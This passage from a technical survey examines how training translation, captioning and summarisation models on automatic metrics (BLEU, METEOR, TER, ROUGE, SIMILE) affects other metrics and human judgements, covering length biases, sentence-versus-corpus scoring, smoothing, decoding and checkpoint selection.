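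The margins are too small to show that matching the costs to the metric matters, because each is again based on single figures from small recurrent networks. In the captioning experiments by Rennie and colleagues, METEOR scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 between random seeds, about the size of the translation difference. The two kinds of cost also used different reference policies (BLEU's heuristic and the chunk-based policy), so the rows differ in more than the metric.

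### Image captions

Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioning network on each of four metrics. One metric, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Higher scores are better in every column, and every row except the second uses greedy decoding.

| Training | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
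| MLE | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| MLE, with beam search | 29.6 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 94.0 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

Each metric was again highest when the model was trained on it, but the gains on the other metrics varied widely. Training on CIDEr improved each of the other metrics by 65% to 78% as much as training on that metric directly. Training on BLEU raised CIDEr by 3.5 points, less than a quarter of the 15.4 points that CIDEr training added.

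Even that smaller benefit depends on the baseline. Beam search alone raised the MLE model's CIDEr score by 3.1 points and its METEOR score by 1.1. Compared with the MLE model using beam search, training on BLEU raised CIDEr by only 0.4 and lowered METEOR by 0.6. Beam search would probably not have helped the BLEU-trained model as much, since it left the CIDEr-trained model's scores unchanged.

Training on METEOR lowered all three other metrics below the MLE baseline, and CIDEr fell by more than 10 points. Compared with training on CIDEr, it raised the METEOR score by only 0.4 points and lowered the CIDEr score by 25.8 points.

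### Metrics that favour long or short outputs

Older translation systems suggest an explanation for the METEOR result. A phrase-based system, the standard kind before neural networks, ranks candidate translations by a weighted sum of component scores, such as a language model's score and a penalty per word. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a way to choose these weights by optimising the metric directly. Each candidate's total changes linearly along any straight line through the space of weights, so the program can calculate exactly where one candidate's total overtakes another's. The metric can change only at those points, and the program picks the interval between them where the metric is best.

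With only a dozen or so weights to set, researchers could repeat the procedure for many metrics. Cer and colleagues tuned the 14 weights of a Chinese–English system to each of 14 metrics and metric variants. The table below shows a selection of the results. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to informative n-grams, and word error rate (WER) is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the reference. Lower is better for TER only.

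| Training | BLEU | NIST | TER | METEOR, default | METEOR, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 31.80 | 12.14 | 76.75 | 43.29 | 43.10 |
| NIST | 31.67 | 12.38 | 75.20 | 43.11 | 43.78 |
| TER | 28.81 | 12.73 | 71.33 | 38.65 | 41.76 |
| WER | 29.88 | 12.64 | 71.85 | 39.76 | 42.37 |
| METEOR, default | 30.04 | 11.53 | 84.74 | 44.68 | 42.99 |
| METEOR, balanced | 31.98 | 12.44 | 74.94 | 42.75 | 43.86 |

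Training on the default METEOR gave a TER of 84.7, which is 13 points worse than training on TER and 8 points worse than training on BLEU. The cause is probably the way METEOR combines precision P, the share of output words that match, with recall R, the share of reference words that the output covers:

F = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

The default value of α is 0.8, which puts most of the weight on recall and so favours long outputs. Suppose the reference has ten words. One translation also has ten words, and eight of them match. Another has fifteen words, of which nine match. Leaving aside METEOR's penalty for broken word order, the scores are:

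| Translation | P | R | F, α = 0.8 | F, α = 0.5 | TER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 words, 8 matching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 15 words, 9 matching | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 60 |

The default METEOR scores the padded translation higher even though it needs three times as many edits. With α = 0.5, precision and recall count equally, and the other translation scores higher. The model that Cer and colleagues trained on this balanced version did much better on TER than the model trained on the default version, and did as well on BLEU as the model trained on BLEU.

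Saparina and Osokin changed the same setting, α, to 0.5 after finding that METEOR's default parameters gave their translation model the wrong signal. The captioning model trained on METEOR may have scored lower on CIDEr and BLEU because it wrote longer captions, but Rennie and colleagues do not report the lengths.

TER and WER have the opposite bias. A missing word counts as one edit, the same as a wrong word. An empty output therefore has an error rate of exactly 100%, and a long, bad output can exceed that. *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization* (Mauser, Hasan and Ney, 2008) reports each model's average output length alongside its scores. Its table also includes PER, a word error rate that ignores order. Lower is better for all three error rates.

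| Training | Words per output | BLEU | NIST | TER | WER | PER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PER | 31.9 | 35.1 | 9.59 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| BLEU | 31.8 | 35.9 | 9.63 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 39.7 |
| NIST | 31.3 | 35.8 | 9.66 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 39.5 |
| TER | 29.2 | 34.6 | 9.41 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| WER | 27.4 | 33.2 | 8.93 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 41.8 |

The model trained on WER produced outputs 14% shorter than the one trained on BLEU, and had the lowest BLEU and NIST scores in the table. The table lists the models from longest to shortest output, which is almost their order by BLEU too. The tuned weights include a word penalty, so output length is one of the easiest things for tuning to change.

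### When the matching metric does not win

Mauser and colleagues expected training on a metric to give the best or nearly the best score on that metric, and their results agree. For three of their five metrics, training on the metric itself gave the best score. TER was slightly better after training on WER, and PER was slightly better after training on NIST.

Among versions of BLEU, too, the model trained on a metric did not always score best on it. Cer and colleagues trained separate models on versions that count n-grams up to length 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model trained on the length-3 version scored 0.7 points higher on the length-4 version than the model trained on that version. The difference could be chance, because repeated runs of the two models had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 points. On the tuning data, the model trained on the length-5 version scored best on the length-4 version.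 Rewarding five-word matches as well helped the search find more four-word matches, but this advantage did not carry over to new text.

Neural models have produced clearer exceptions. Shen and colleagues compared three losses for minimum risk training (MRT) on their Chinese–English validation set:

| Training | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | NIST (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
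| MLE | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| MRT on BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| MRT on TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| MRT on NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on BLEU gave the best TER, ahead of training on TER, and matched training on NIST when scored by NIST. Shen and colleagues think this may be because the training losses score single sentences while the metrics score the whole corpus. They chose BLEU as their standard loss because it improved all three metrics. On the five test sets, training on BLEU reduced TER by 6.1 to 8.3 points.

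In Shen and colleagues' experiments, training on TER cut NIST by 27% without improving BLEU. The model may have learned to write short outputs, which NIST penalises, but this is untested because the paper does not report output lengths for the three losses. In Cer and colleagues' Chinese–English results, by contrast, the model trained on TER had the highest NIST score of all. TER and NIST can therefore conflict in one system and agree in another, perhaps depending on whether the outputs are initially too long or too short.

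### A semantic reward that raised BLEU

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) write in *Beyond BLEU* that, since Och's work, phrase-based systems have usually scored highest on a given metric when trained on it. Their own experiment is the strongest exception, because training on SIMILE, a reward based on meaning, gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU.

SIMILE represents each sentence as the average of 300-dimensional vectors for its subword units. The similarity of two sentences, SIM, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Wieting and colleagues trained the subword vectors on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, so that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors even if they share few words.

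SIM alone did not work as a reward, because the model learned to write long sentences and often repeated words. Penalising only outputs longer than the reference made them too short. The final version penalises any difference in length:

SIMILE = LP^0.25 × SIM, with LP = exp(1 − longer length / shorter length)

An output half or twice as long as the reference loses 22% of its score.

They trained convolutional networks to translate from four languages into English, with 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs for each language. After MLE, they continued training on a weighted sum of the likelihood loss and the MRT loss, using eight candidates from beam search for the MRT loss.

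| Training | BLEU, German | BLEU, Czech | BLEU, Russian | BLEU, Turkish | SIM, German | SIM, Czech | SIM, Russian | SIM, Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 27.52 | 17.02 | 17.92 | 14.47 | 76.19 | 67.55 | 69.13 | 65.97 |
| BLEU | 27.92 | 17.38 | 17.97 | 15.10 | 76.28 | 67.87 | 69.29 | 66.53 |
| Half of each | 28.25 | 17.52 | 18.26 | 15.40 | 76.92 | 68.26 | 70.32 | 67.14 |
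| SIMILE | 28.56 | 17.60 | 18.44 | 15.47 | 77.52 | 68.89 | 70.69 | 67.76 |

On average, training on SIMILE raised BLEU by 0.79 points, and training on BLEU raised it by 0.36. The difference is statistically significant for all four languages, but the significance test resampled the test sentences, so it does not account for variation between training runs.

For each evaluation metric, Wieting and colleagues chose the training settings that scored best on that metric on validation data. BLEU therefore helped select the models in the BLEU columns, so it was not fully held out either, and the BLEU and SIM scores in a row may come from different models. The BLEU-trained models were selected the same way, so selection does not explain why they came second.

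Wieting and colleagues think SIMILE is easier to optimise than BLEU because it gives partial credit. Among the eight candidate translations of a German sentence, 85% of pairs had different BLEU scores and 99% had different SIMILE scores. When two candidates tie, MRT does not favour either. On the German validation set, training on SIMILE reduced even the expected BLEU loss faster than training on BLEU did.

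Ties between candidates' scores cannot fully explain SIMILE's lead over BLEU. If they did, the lead should have shrunk with more candidates, because the scores would have been more varied. Wieting and colleagues expected this, but the lead grew.

SIMILE also puts more weight on words that carry meaning. Compared with BLEU training, it improved F1 by 1.5 points for numbers and 0.6 for nouns, averaged over the four languages, but made almost no difference for words such as "the" and "a". A correct noun or number also counts towards BLEU and can complete several n-grams at once.

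The rise in BLEU is more surprising because the reward, SIMILE, ignores word order. It averages the vectors, so "he read the book" and "the book he read" get the same score. The likelihood loss may have kept the model from learning to scramble word order, and beam search supplied only candidates to which the model already gave high probability. Wieting and colleagues included the likelihood loss partly because SIMILE does not measure fluency. Saparina and Osokin trained their word-ordering model on the Kendall-tau distance without a separate likelihood loss to preserve its phrases.

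Higher BLEU and SIM scores did not guarantee better translations. Translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the reference's meaning. SIMILE training got the highest average rating for German, Czech and Russian. For Turkish it got the lowest, at 0.78 against 0.98 for MLE and 1.03 for BLEU training, even though it raised BLEU by one point and SIM by 1.8. The Turkish model repeated itself, but the repetition lowered both scores by less than its other improvements raised them. Wieting and colleagues suspect that SIMILE needs a reasonably good model to start from, as Turkish had the lowest BLEU score.

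### Training on BLEU and testing on word order

In word ordering, training on BLEU had no effect on the number of inverted pairs. Japanese-English translation is a useful comparison because the two languages order their clauses very differently. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system on BLEU for a shared task on Japanese scientific papers and also reported RIBES, a metric that Isozaki and colleagues developed for such language pairs. RIBES is based mainly on the rank correlation of the matched words, so it is similar to the Kendall-tau distance.

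Neubig trained seven models that differed in their attention mechanism and in their use of a bilingual dictionary. The table gives averages over the seven. In the second row, the decoder gives longer outputs a bonus, but the trained models are unchanged.

| Training and decoding | BLEU | RIBES | Output length, % of reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 23.5 | 74.7 | 90 |
| MLE, with a bonus for length | 25.2 | 74.5 | 100 |
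| MRT on BLEU | 26.1 | 75.7 | 98 |

MRT raised BLEU by 2.6 points over plain MLE, but the MLE outputs were 10% too short. Correcting their length with a bonus at decoding time gained 1.6 points, so only the remaining 0.9 points required MRT. MRT also improved RIBES by 0.7 to 1.6 points in all seven models, while the length bonus did not improve it.

The RIBES result is therefore better evidence than the BLEU result that training changed more than length. It also shows that BLEU training can improve word order when the model makes serious ordering errors and is free to choose its words. But RIBES also depends on the share of output words that match the reference, so better word choice may account for some of the gain.

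### When gains carry over

None of these experiments isolates why a gain on one metric carries over to another, but the results are consistent with a simple explanation. A gain carries over if both metrics reward a change the model can make, and the training metric does not also reward something the other penalises. Better word choice meets both conditions for BLEU, CIDEr and SIMILE. The default METEOR and recall-based scores reward padding an output with likely words, but BLEU and TER penalise it.

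The effect on other metrics depends on the model's abilities as well as the metrics' definitions. Cer and colleagues found that models trained on TER and WER scored within about a point of each other on both metrics, less than the variation between runs, even though TER, unlike WER, counts moving a phrase as one edit and might therefore encourage bolder reordering. They suggest that phrase-based systems lacked the features to exploit this difference, or that having several references made large movements unnecessary.

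Improvement on a second metric is weak evidence of better output if that metric belongs to the same family as the training metric. TER and WER both count word edits, so a gain on WER adds little when the model was trained on TER. In both language pairs that Cer and colleagues tested, models did best on metrics of the type they were trained on, and those trained on edit distance or default METEOR did badly on most others. Models trained on BLEU, NIST or the balanced METEOR lost less on other metrics. A metric from another family, together with average output length, is a stricter check.

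Training on a mixture of metrics usually produces a compromise. Mauser and colleagues trained a model on the sum of TER and 100 − BLEU. It came within 0.5 points of the best BLEU score and 0.3 of the best TER, and its outputs were of intermediate length. The mixture of BLEU and SIMILE scored between the models trained on each metric alone in all eight comparisons, so adding BLEU to the SIMILE reward lowered the BLEU score. Rennie and colleagues tried mixtures for image captions, and none did better overall than CIDEr alone.

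## Differences between the score optimised and the score reported

When researchers train a model on BLEU and report a gain in BLEU, they usually mean two different scores. In Shen and colleagues' Chinese–English experiment, which gained up to 7.2 points, the two differed in at least four ways:

| | BLEU in training | BLEU in the test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text scored | One sentence | The whole test set |
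| Smoothing | Yes | No |
| References per sentence | 1 | 4 |
| Outputs scored | Up to 100 random samples, plus the reference | One, from a beam of 10 |

Wherever the two scores disagree, a model can improve its training cost without improving the target metric.

### Sentence scores and corpus scores

To compute BLEU for a test set, a program adds up the matching n-grams of all the sentences and then divides by the total number of n-grams. Training needs a score for each sentence, and the average of those scores is a different quantity. Suppose a test set has one sentence of 2 words and one of 20, and we look only at the share of words that match the reference:

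| | 2-word sentence | 20-word sentence | Average of the two shares | Pooled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 2 match | 10 match | 0.75 | 12/22 = 0.55 |
| System B | 1 matches | 14 match | 0.60 | 15/22 = 0.68 |

System A has the better average, but system B has the better pooled score. Averaging gives a word in the short sentence ten times the weight of a word in the long one. This matters because the network's parameters affect all sentences at once, so training has to trade some sentences off against others.

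Edunov and colleagues noticed a related problem when they trained a small recurrent network. The candidate translations of a short sentence have a wider range of BLEU scores than those of a long one, so short sentences dominate the updates. The researchers put all sentences on the same scale by dividing each sentence's scores by the difference between its best and worst scores. Pooled BLEU gives long sentences more weight than this scaling does.

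Sentence scores and corpus BLEU also disagree in real systems. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, tuned the weights of Arabic–English phrase-based systems on either sentence scores or an approximation of corpus BLEU. The approximation scores each sentence together with a running total of n-gram counts from other outputs. On a set of TED talks, switching from sentence scores to this approximation lowered the average sentence score on the tuning data from 32.0 to 31.5 and raised corpus BLEU from 26.96 to 27.06.

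Sentence-level BLEU scores are still used as rewards. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a program that computes them on GPUs during training, because computing BLEU for every batch on a CPU is slow.

### The TER result in minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues' model trained on TER had a slightly worse TER than their model trained on BLEU. They attribute this to the difference between sentence-level and corpus-level scores.

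For TER, the corpus score and the average sentence score differ only in how they weight the sentences. Corpus TER is the total number of edits divided by the total length of the references, which equals the average of the sentence scores weighted by reference length. Using the number of edits as the training cost, instead of edits per word, would therefore remove the difference. No similar change works for BLEU, because its geometric mean and brevity penalty apply to the corpus totals, so each sentence's contribution depends on all the others.

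Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne (2020), in *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives*, tested the explanation more directly. They continued training an English–German transformer with minimum risk training (MRT), using eight samples per sentence. In one version, they scored each sample separately. In the other, they sorted each sentence's samples by score and joined the best sample of every sentence in the batch into one document, the second-best samples into another, and so on. Each sample then received its document's score. The table shows the results for batches whose sentences all came from the same text. The MRT models in each column were trained on that column's metric.

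| Further training | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.7 | 39.2 |
| Likelihood | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| MRT, sentence scores | 43.5 | 40.5 |
| MRT, document scores, sorted samples | 43.9 | 38.9 |
| MRT, document scores, unsorted samples | 43.0 | – |

Training on sentence TER made TER worse, and training on document TER improved it slightly. With sentences from different texts in each batch, TER was 39.4 after training on sentence TER and 39.0 after training on document TER. This fits the explanation, but in the last row, where Saunders and colleagues grouped the samples at random, training on document BLEU worked less well than training on sentence BLEU. Scoring larger units is therefore not enough, and much of the benefit seems to come from sorting the samples, which relies on sentence scores.

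They suspect that TER is too noisy on single sentences. Sentence BLEU has its own weakness, the tied scores that Wieting and colleagues noted. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) found training on sentence BLEU less stable than training on BLEURT, and attributed this to such ties.

The odd TER result also has a simpler possible explanation. Shen and colleagues chose the sharpness parameter α and the number of samples by their effect on BLEU, then used the same settings for all three losses. They also compared the losses on the validation set they had used to choose those settings. These choices alone could account for the BLEU-trained model's 0.35-point advantage in TER.

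### Smoothing and short translations

The usual way to keep a sentence's BLEU score from being zero, known as BLEU+1, is to add one to the counts. If m of an output's h n-grams match, the precision becomes:

pₙ = (m + 1) / (h + 1)

Some smoothed versions of BLEU leave the count of single words unchanged. Nakov and colleagues studied one that smooths all four precisions and found that tuning on it made translations too short.

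One cause is that smoothing raises the precisions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Suppose a ten-word output has one matching four-gram out of seven, and one more word would complete a second match. Without smoothing, the extra word raises the four-gram precision from 1/7 to 2/8, an increase of 75%. With smoothing, the precision rises from 2/8 to 3/9, an increase of only 33%. Smoothing therefore reduces the gain from adding the word, while the brevity penalty for omitting it stays the same.

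The other cause is that a sentence score ignores the total length. Suppose two references have ten words each and the outputs have 8 and 12. The outputs total 20 words, the same as the references, so corpus BLEU applies no brevity penalty. When the sentences are scored separately, the penalty lowers the short output's score by 22%, and the long output gets no bonus to offset it.

Nakov and colleagues' best-known correction adds one word to the reference length in the brevity penalty, to match the extra n-gram in the precisions. The table compares this correction with the original BLEU+1 and with their approximation of corpus BLEU. Lengths are for the tuning data, as percentages of the reference length, and BLEU scores are for the test data. In the "TED swapped" columns, the tuning and test sets are exchanged.

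| Score used for tuning | Length, NIST | Length, TED | Length, TED swapped | BLEU, NIST | BLEU, TED | BLEU, TED swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU+1 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 48.45 | 26.34 | 26.45 |
| BLEU+1, corrected penalty | 98.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 48.65 | 26.38 | 27.10 |
| Corpus BLEU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.59 | 26.20 | 26.74 |

The correction brought the length closer to the reference every time, but it raised BLEU substantially only once, by 0.65 points. Besides restoring a balance, it directly favours longer output, because an output of exactly the right length is now scored as if it were one word too short. This lowers the score of a ten-word sentence by about 10%.

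The optimiser is at most a small part of the problem. When Nakov and colleagues used BLEU+1 with a different optimiser, one that normally produces translations of the right length, the translations were also 1 to 3% too short. A perfect length on the tuning data also does not guarantee one on the test data. In the ordinary TED setting, the system tuned on corpus BLEU produced test translations 1% longer than the references, and its BLEU score was slightly lower than that of the system tuned on plain BLEU+1.

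Smoothing has a much larger effect on short sentences. Under this version of BLEU+1, a five-word output with no correct words scores 23 out of 100, while a twenty-word one scores 5. The choice of training sentences should therefore matter, and *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation* (Nakov and Vogel, 2017) found that it does. With one reference per sentence, tuning on the shorter half of the sentences gave a BLEU score of 27.4 and a brevity penalty of 0.894, where 1 means no penalty. Tuning on the longer half gave 29.5 and 0.969.

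Training neural translation models on BLEU+1 can make their outputs longer. This happened with Neubig's Japanese–English models, although the outputs of all seven were still slightly shorter than the references.

Another option is a different sentence score, such as GLEU, which was used in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). GLEU counts all n-grams of one to four tokens together and takes the smaller of precision and recall. Leaving words out lowers recall, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty. The Google researchers found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU on whole test sets, but a model trained on it is still optimising a proxy for BLEU.

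### Simplified metrics

Saparina and Osokin trained on a reduced version of METEOR that counts only exact matches, while the full metric also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms. If the reference has "walking" and the model writes "walks", full METEOR can count a match, but the reduced version gives "walks" no more credit than an unrelated word such as "bicycle".

The parameters differed too. METEOR multiplies its combination of precision and recall by a factor for broken word order:

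1 − γ (chunks / matched words)^β

For translation, Saparina and Osokin set β to 2 and γ to 0.5 in the training cost, and weighted precision and recall equally. With these values, a translation with ten matched words loses 2% of its score if the words fall in two chunks and 12.5% if they fall in five.

The changed parameters applied only to the cost function, and the reported test scores used the original METEOR. The default parameters had given the model the wrong signal in training, so they may also mislead people who read the test scores. The mismatch might help explain why METEOR costs had a smaller advantage over BLEU costs in translation than in code generation, where the test metric also counted only exact matches.

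Metric names can hide smaller differences. Rennie and colleagues trained their captioning models on CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr designed to be harder to exploit, but they label the metric only as "CIDEr" in their results tables.

These choices come on top of the heuristic completions that SEARNN uses for BLEU, which already make the costs approximate.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and beam search

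Many papers train on random samples or greedy outputs but report results with beam search, which usually makes the gain from metric training smaller.

In Rennie and colleagues' captioning work, beam search added 3.1 CIDEr points to the simplest network when it was trained on likelihood and nothing when it was trained on CIDEr. This reduced the advantage of CIDEr training from 15.4 points to 12.3. For their three other networks, beam search added 1.5 to 2.3 points after likelihood training and 0.1 to 0.3 after CIDEr training.

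A likely reason is that metric training makes the model more certain. Rennie and colleagues give the average log-probability per word of each caption for a photo of a boat in an unusual place. Converted to probabilities, these averages show that a typical word in the top caption had a probability of 29% under a group of likelihood-trained models and 82% under the same kind of models trained on CIDEr. When one word has 82% of the probability at each step, other sequences in the beam rarely overtake the greedy one.

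Beam search can also make the likelihood baseline look worse than it is. Likelihood models tend to give short outputs too much probability, and a wider beam finds more of them. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian–English system lowered BLEU by more than 20 points on the whole test set, but by less than 2 on sentences of up to ten words. Correcting for length during decoding almost eliminated the loss. If a paper doesn't apply this correction to its baseline, some of the gain it attributes to metric training may come only from fixing output length.

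### Tokenisation and the number of references

BLEU depends on how the text is split into tokens. Nakov and colleagues scored the same translations with two standard tools. The first used the tokens it received, and the second split the text again after they had restored its normal spacing and capital letters. On the TED data, the system tuned on BLEU+1 scored 26.34 with the first tool and 25.30 with the second. Many published gains are not much larger than this gap. The corrected brevity penalty had a negligible effect with either tool, raising BLEU by 0.04 with the first and lowering it by 0.09 with the second.

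Neural models usually generate pieces of words, and BLEU computed on those pieces during training can differ from BLEU computed on whole words. When pieces are scored directly, "walk-ed" gets partial credit against "walk-ing", which it would not get as a whole word, and a run of four pieces may cover only two words.

Training data normally has one reference translation per sentence, even when the test set has four. A model that writes "film" where the only training reference has "movie" loses points in training, although one of four test references might well contain "film". Having several references also makes the brevity penalty more lenient, because scoring tools commonly use the reference closest in length to the output. In Nakov and Vogel's experiments, tuning on the full set of sentences gave a brevity penalty of 0.972 with four references and 0.934 with one.

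### Choosing the checkpoint

Researchers save checkpoints of the model during training and keep one for the test. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation BLEU also optimises BLEU, even if the loss never used it. The Google researchers continued reward training until BLEU on a development set stopped improving. Saunders and colleagues trained until validation BLEU converged, apparently also for the models whose cost was TER.

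When a checkpoint is chosen for its high validation score, that score tends to overstate its quality, because some checkpoints score well by chance. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 BLEU points, the highest score will on average be 0.56 points too high. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set removes this bias, but Shen and colleagues did not do this when they compared losses.

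The likelihood-trained baseline should also be selected by the task metric. Rennie and colleagues chose most of their likelihood models by validation CIDEr, which makes the later gain in CIDEr easier to trust. Neubig kept the likelihood model with the best validation likelihood. A checkpoint with a slightly worse likelihood might have had a better BLEU score, which would have reduced the gain from MRT.

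Testing on separate data does not remove a model's bias toward whatever the metric rewards. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) examined this bias in the selection of training data instead of checkpoints, by fine-tuning a small language model on translations that a quality metric had selected. The resulting models scored higher on the metric that had selected their data and on similar metrics. Most other metrics also showed an improvement from selection, but the bias made it hard to tell which metric had selected the best data.

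### What a paper needs to report

To interpret a gain from metric training, a reader needs to know:

- the exact training cost, including the unit of text, smoothing, number of references, tokenisation and any changed parameters
- the program and settings behind the test score
- how each model decoded, with beam size and length correction tuned separately for the baseline
- the average output length of each model relative to the references
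- which metric chose the checkpoints, for the baseline as well
- the spread over repeated runs
- the training cost on the test set, before and after training.

The last item would have helped explain the odd TER result. Shen and colleagues reported only corpus TER for their three losses. If the model trained on sentence TER had the lowest average sentence TER, their explanation is probably right. If the BLEU-trained model had a lower average, training on sentence TER had failed to optimise sentence TER, and the difference between sentence and corpus scores would not explain why.

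## Whether human judges see the gain

A gain in BLEU or ROUGE can pass every check in the previous section and still make no difference to a reader. The direct test is to show people outputs from a metric-trained model next to outputs from the same model trained only by maximum likelihood (MLE), but few researchers have done this. Of three early studies that did, one found a clear preference for the metric-trained model, one found no difference, and one found that training on the metric had made the output much harder to read.

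### A gain of five to seven BLEU points

Shen and colleagues gained 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points on Chinese–English with minimum risk training (MRT). They then asked two people to compare the MRT and MLE translations of 100 sentences drawn at random from the test sets, without knowing which was which.

| | MRT better | Equal | MLE better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Evaluator 2 | 53% | 22% | 25% |

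The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 22 would occur less than once in a thousand tries, and a split of 53 to 25 about twice in a thousand. The totals don't show how often the two evaluators agreed on the same sentence, or how much better the preferred translations were.

The evaluators may have noticed mistakes like the one in a published example, where the source sentence lists the members of a US delegation, including two Senate policy assistants. The MLE translation turns the two assistants into a single "chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the MRT translation gets them right. The MLE mistake would lower the BLEU score, and a human reader would also object to it.

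### A gain of less than one point

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes a similar test on English–French with a much stronger baseline. The researchers trained eight networks by MLE, refined them with reinforcement learning on a sentence-level score similar to BLEU, and combined them into one system. Raters fluent in both languages scored four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

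| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, MLE only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating did not change. The Google researchers offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what raters see as quality.

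Their table allows a rough check. Going from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points, or 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have raised ratings by about 0.14. If the ratings of two translations of the same sentence typically differ by about a point, the average difference over 500 sentences has a standard error of 0.045, and a rise of 0.14 would have been detectable. If they differ by a point and a half, it could easily have been missed. The rate may also be too high, because BLEU may understate how much raters prefer neural translations. The result weakly suggests that these BLEU points improved translations less for readers than ordinary ones do, but 500 sentences are too few to settle it.

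The researchers therefore left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data, where neural networks trained by MLE alone closed 58 to 87% of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators.

### Higher ROUGE and worse summaries

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) trained a recurrent network to summarise news articles, first with MLE and then with self-critical training. The second stage used ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with the likelihood loss. Five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing where the summaries came from.

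| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE-L and MLE | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest scores in both ROUGE columns got the worst human ratings by a wide margin. Its summaries tended to break into fragments towards the end. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, contains the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50, against 42 for the MLE model's summary of the same article.

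Such fragments can raise ROUGE because it is computed here as an F1 score, which measures matches against the combined length of the summary and reference. Adding words raises the score whenever the fraction of them that match the reference is more than half the current score. At a ROUGE-1 score of 40, that means more than one word in five, a threshold that stray words like "the race" will often meet in a summary of a race report. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead did not fix the problem, and the resulting summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

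Mixing in the likelihood loss fixed the problem, since broken sentences are improbable as text. Paulus and colleagues also conclude that the mixed model is better than the MLE model, but its lead is only about 0.3 points on both scales and they give no measure of spread. With 100 articles, a lead of that size is distinguishable from chance only if the per-article difference between the two models' ratings has a standard deviation below about 1.5. The raters also did not score accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Formula 1 article reads well enough, but it calls Jenson Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not.

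*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reused these ratings to compare metrics. A language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well. This is consistent with the idea that each loss makes up for the other's weakness, but it is not independent support because it comes from the same ratings.

Another remedy is to keep the reward away from individual words. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrote them. Three raters per article compared the summaries of 100 articles with those of another group's model and found them more relevant and more readable. *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) developed the approach further.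 In its evaluation, on only 20 articles, raters again found better relevance but no noticeable difference in readability. Neither evaluation included the same system without the reward, so they show that metric training can leave text readable, but not that it improved the summaries.

### Picking the summary with the best ROUGE score

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, avoided broken sentences by testing ROUGE on summaries a model would ordinarily write. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a model trained on human-written summaries, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and had people compare it with the reference summary. Quality still peaked early and then declined as the number of candidates grew. When a reward model trained on human choices selected the summary instead, quality kept improving for longer and reached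 a much higher peak.

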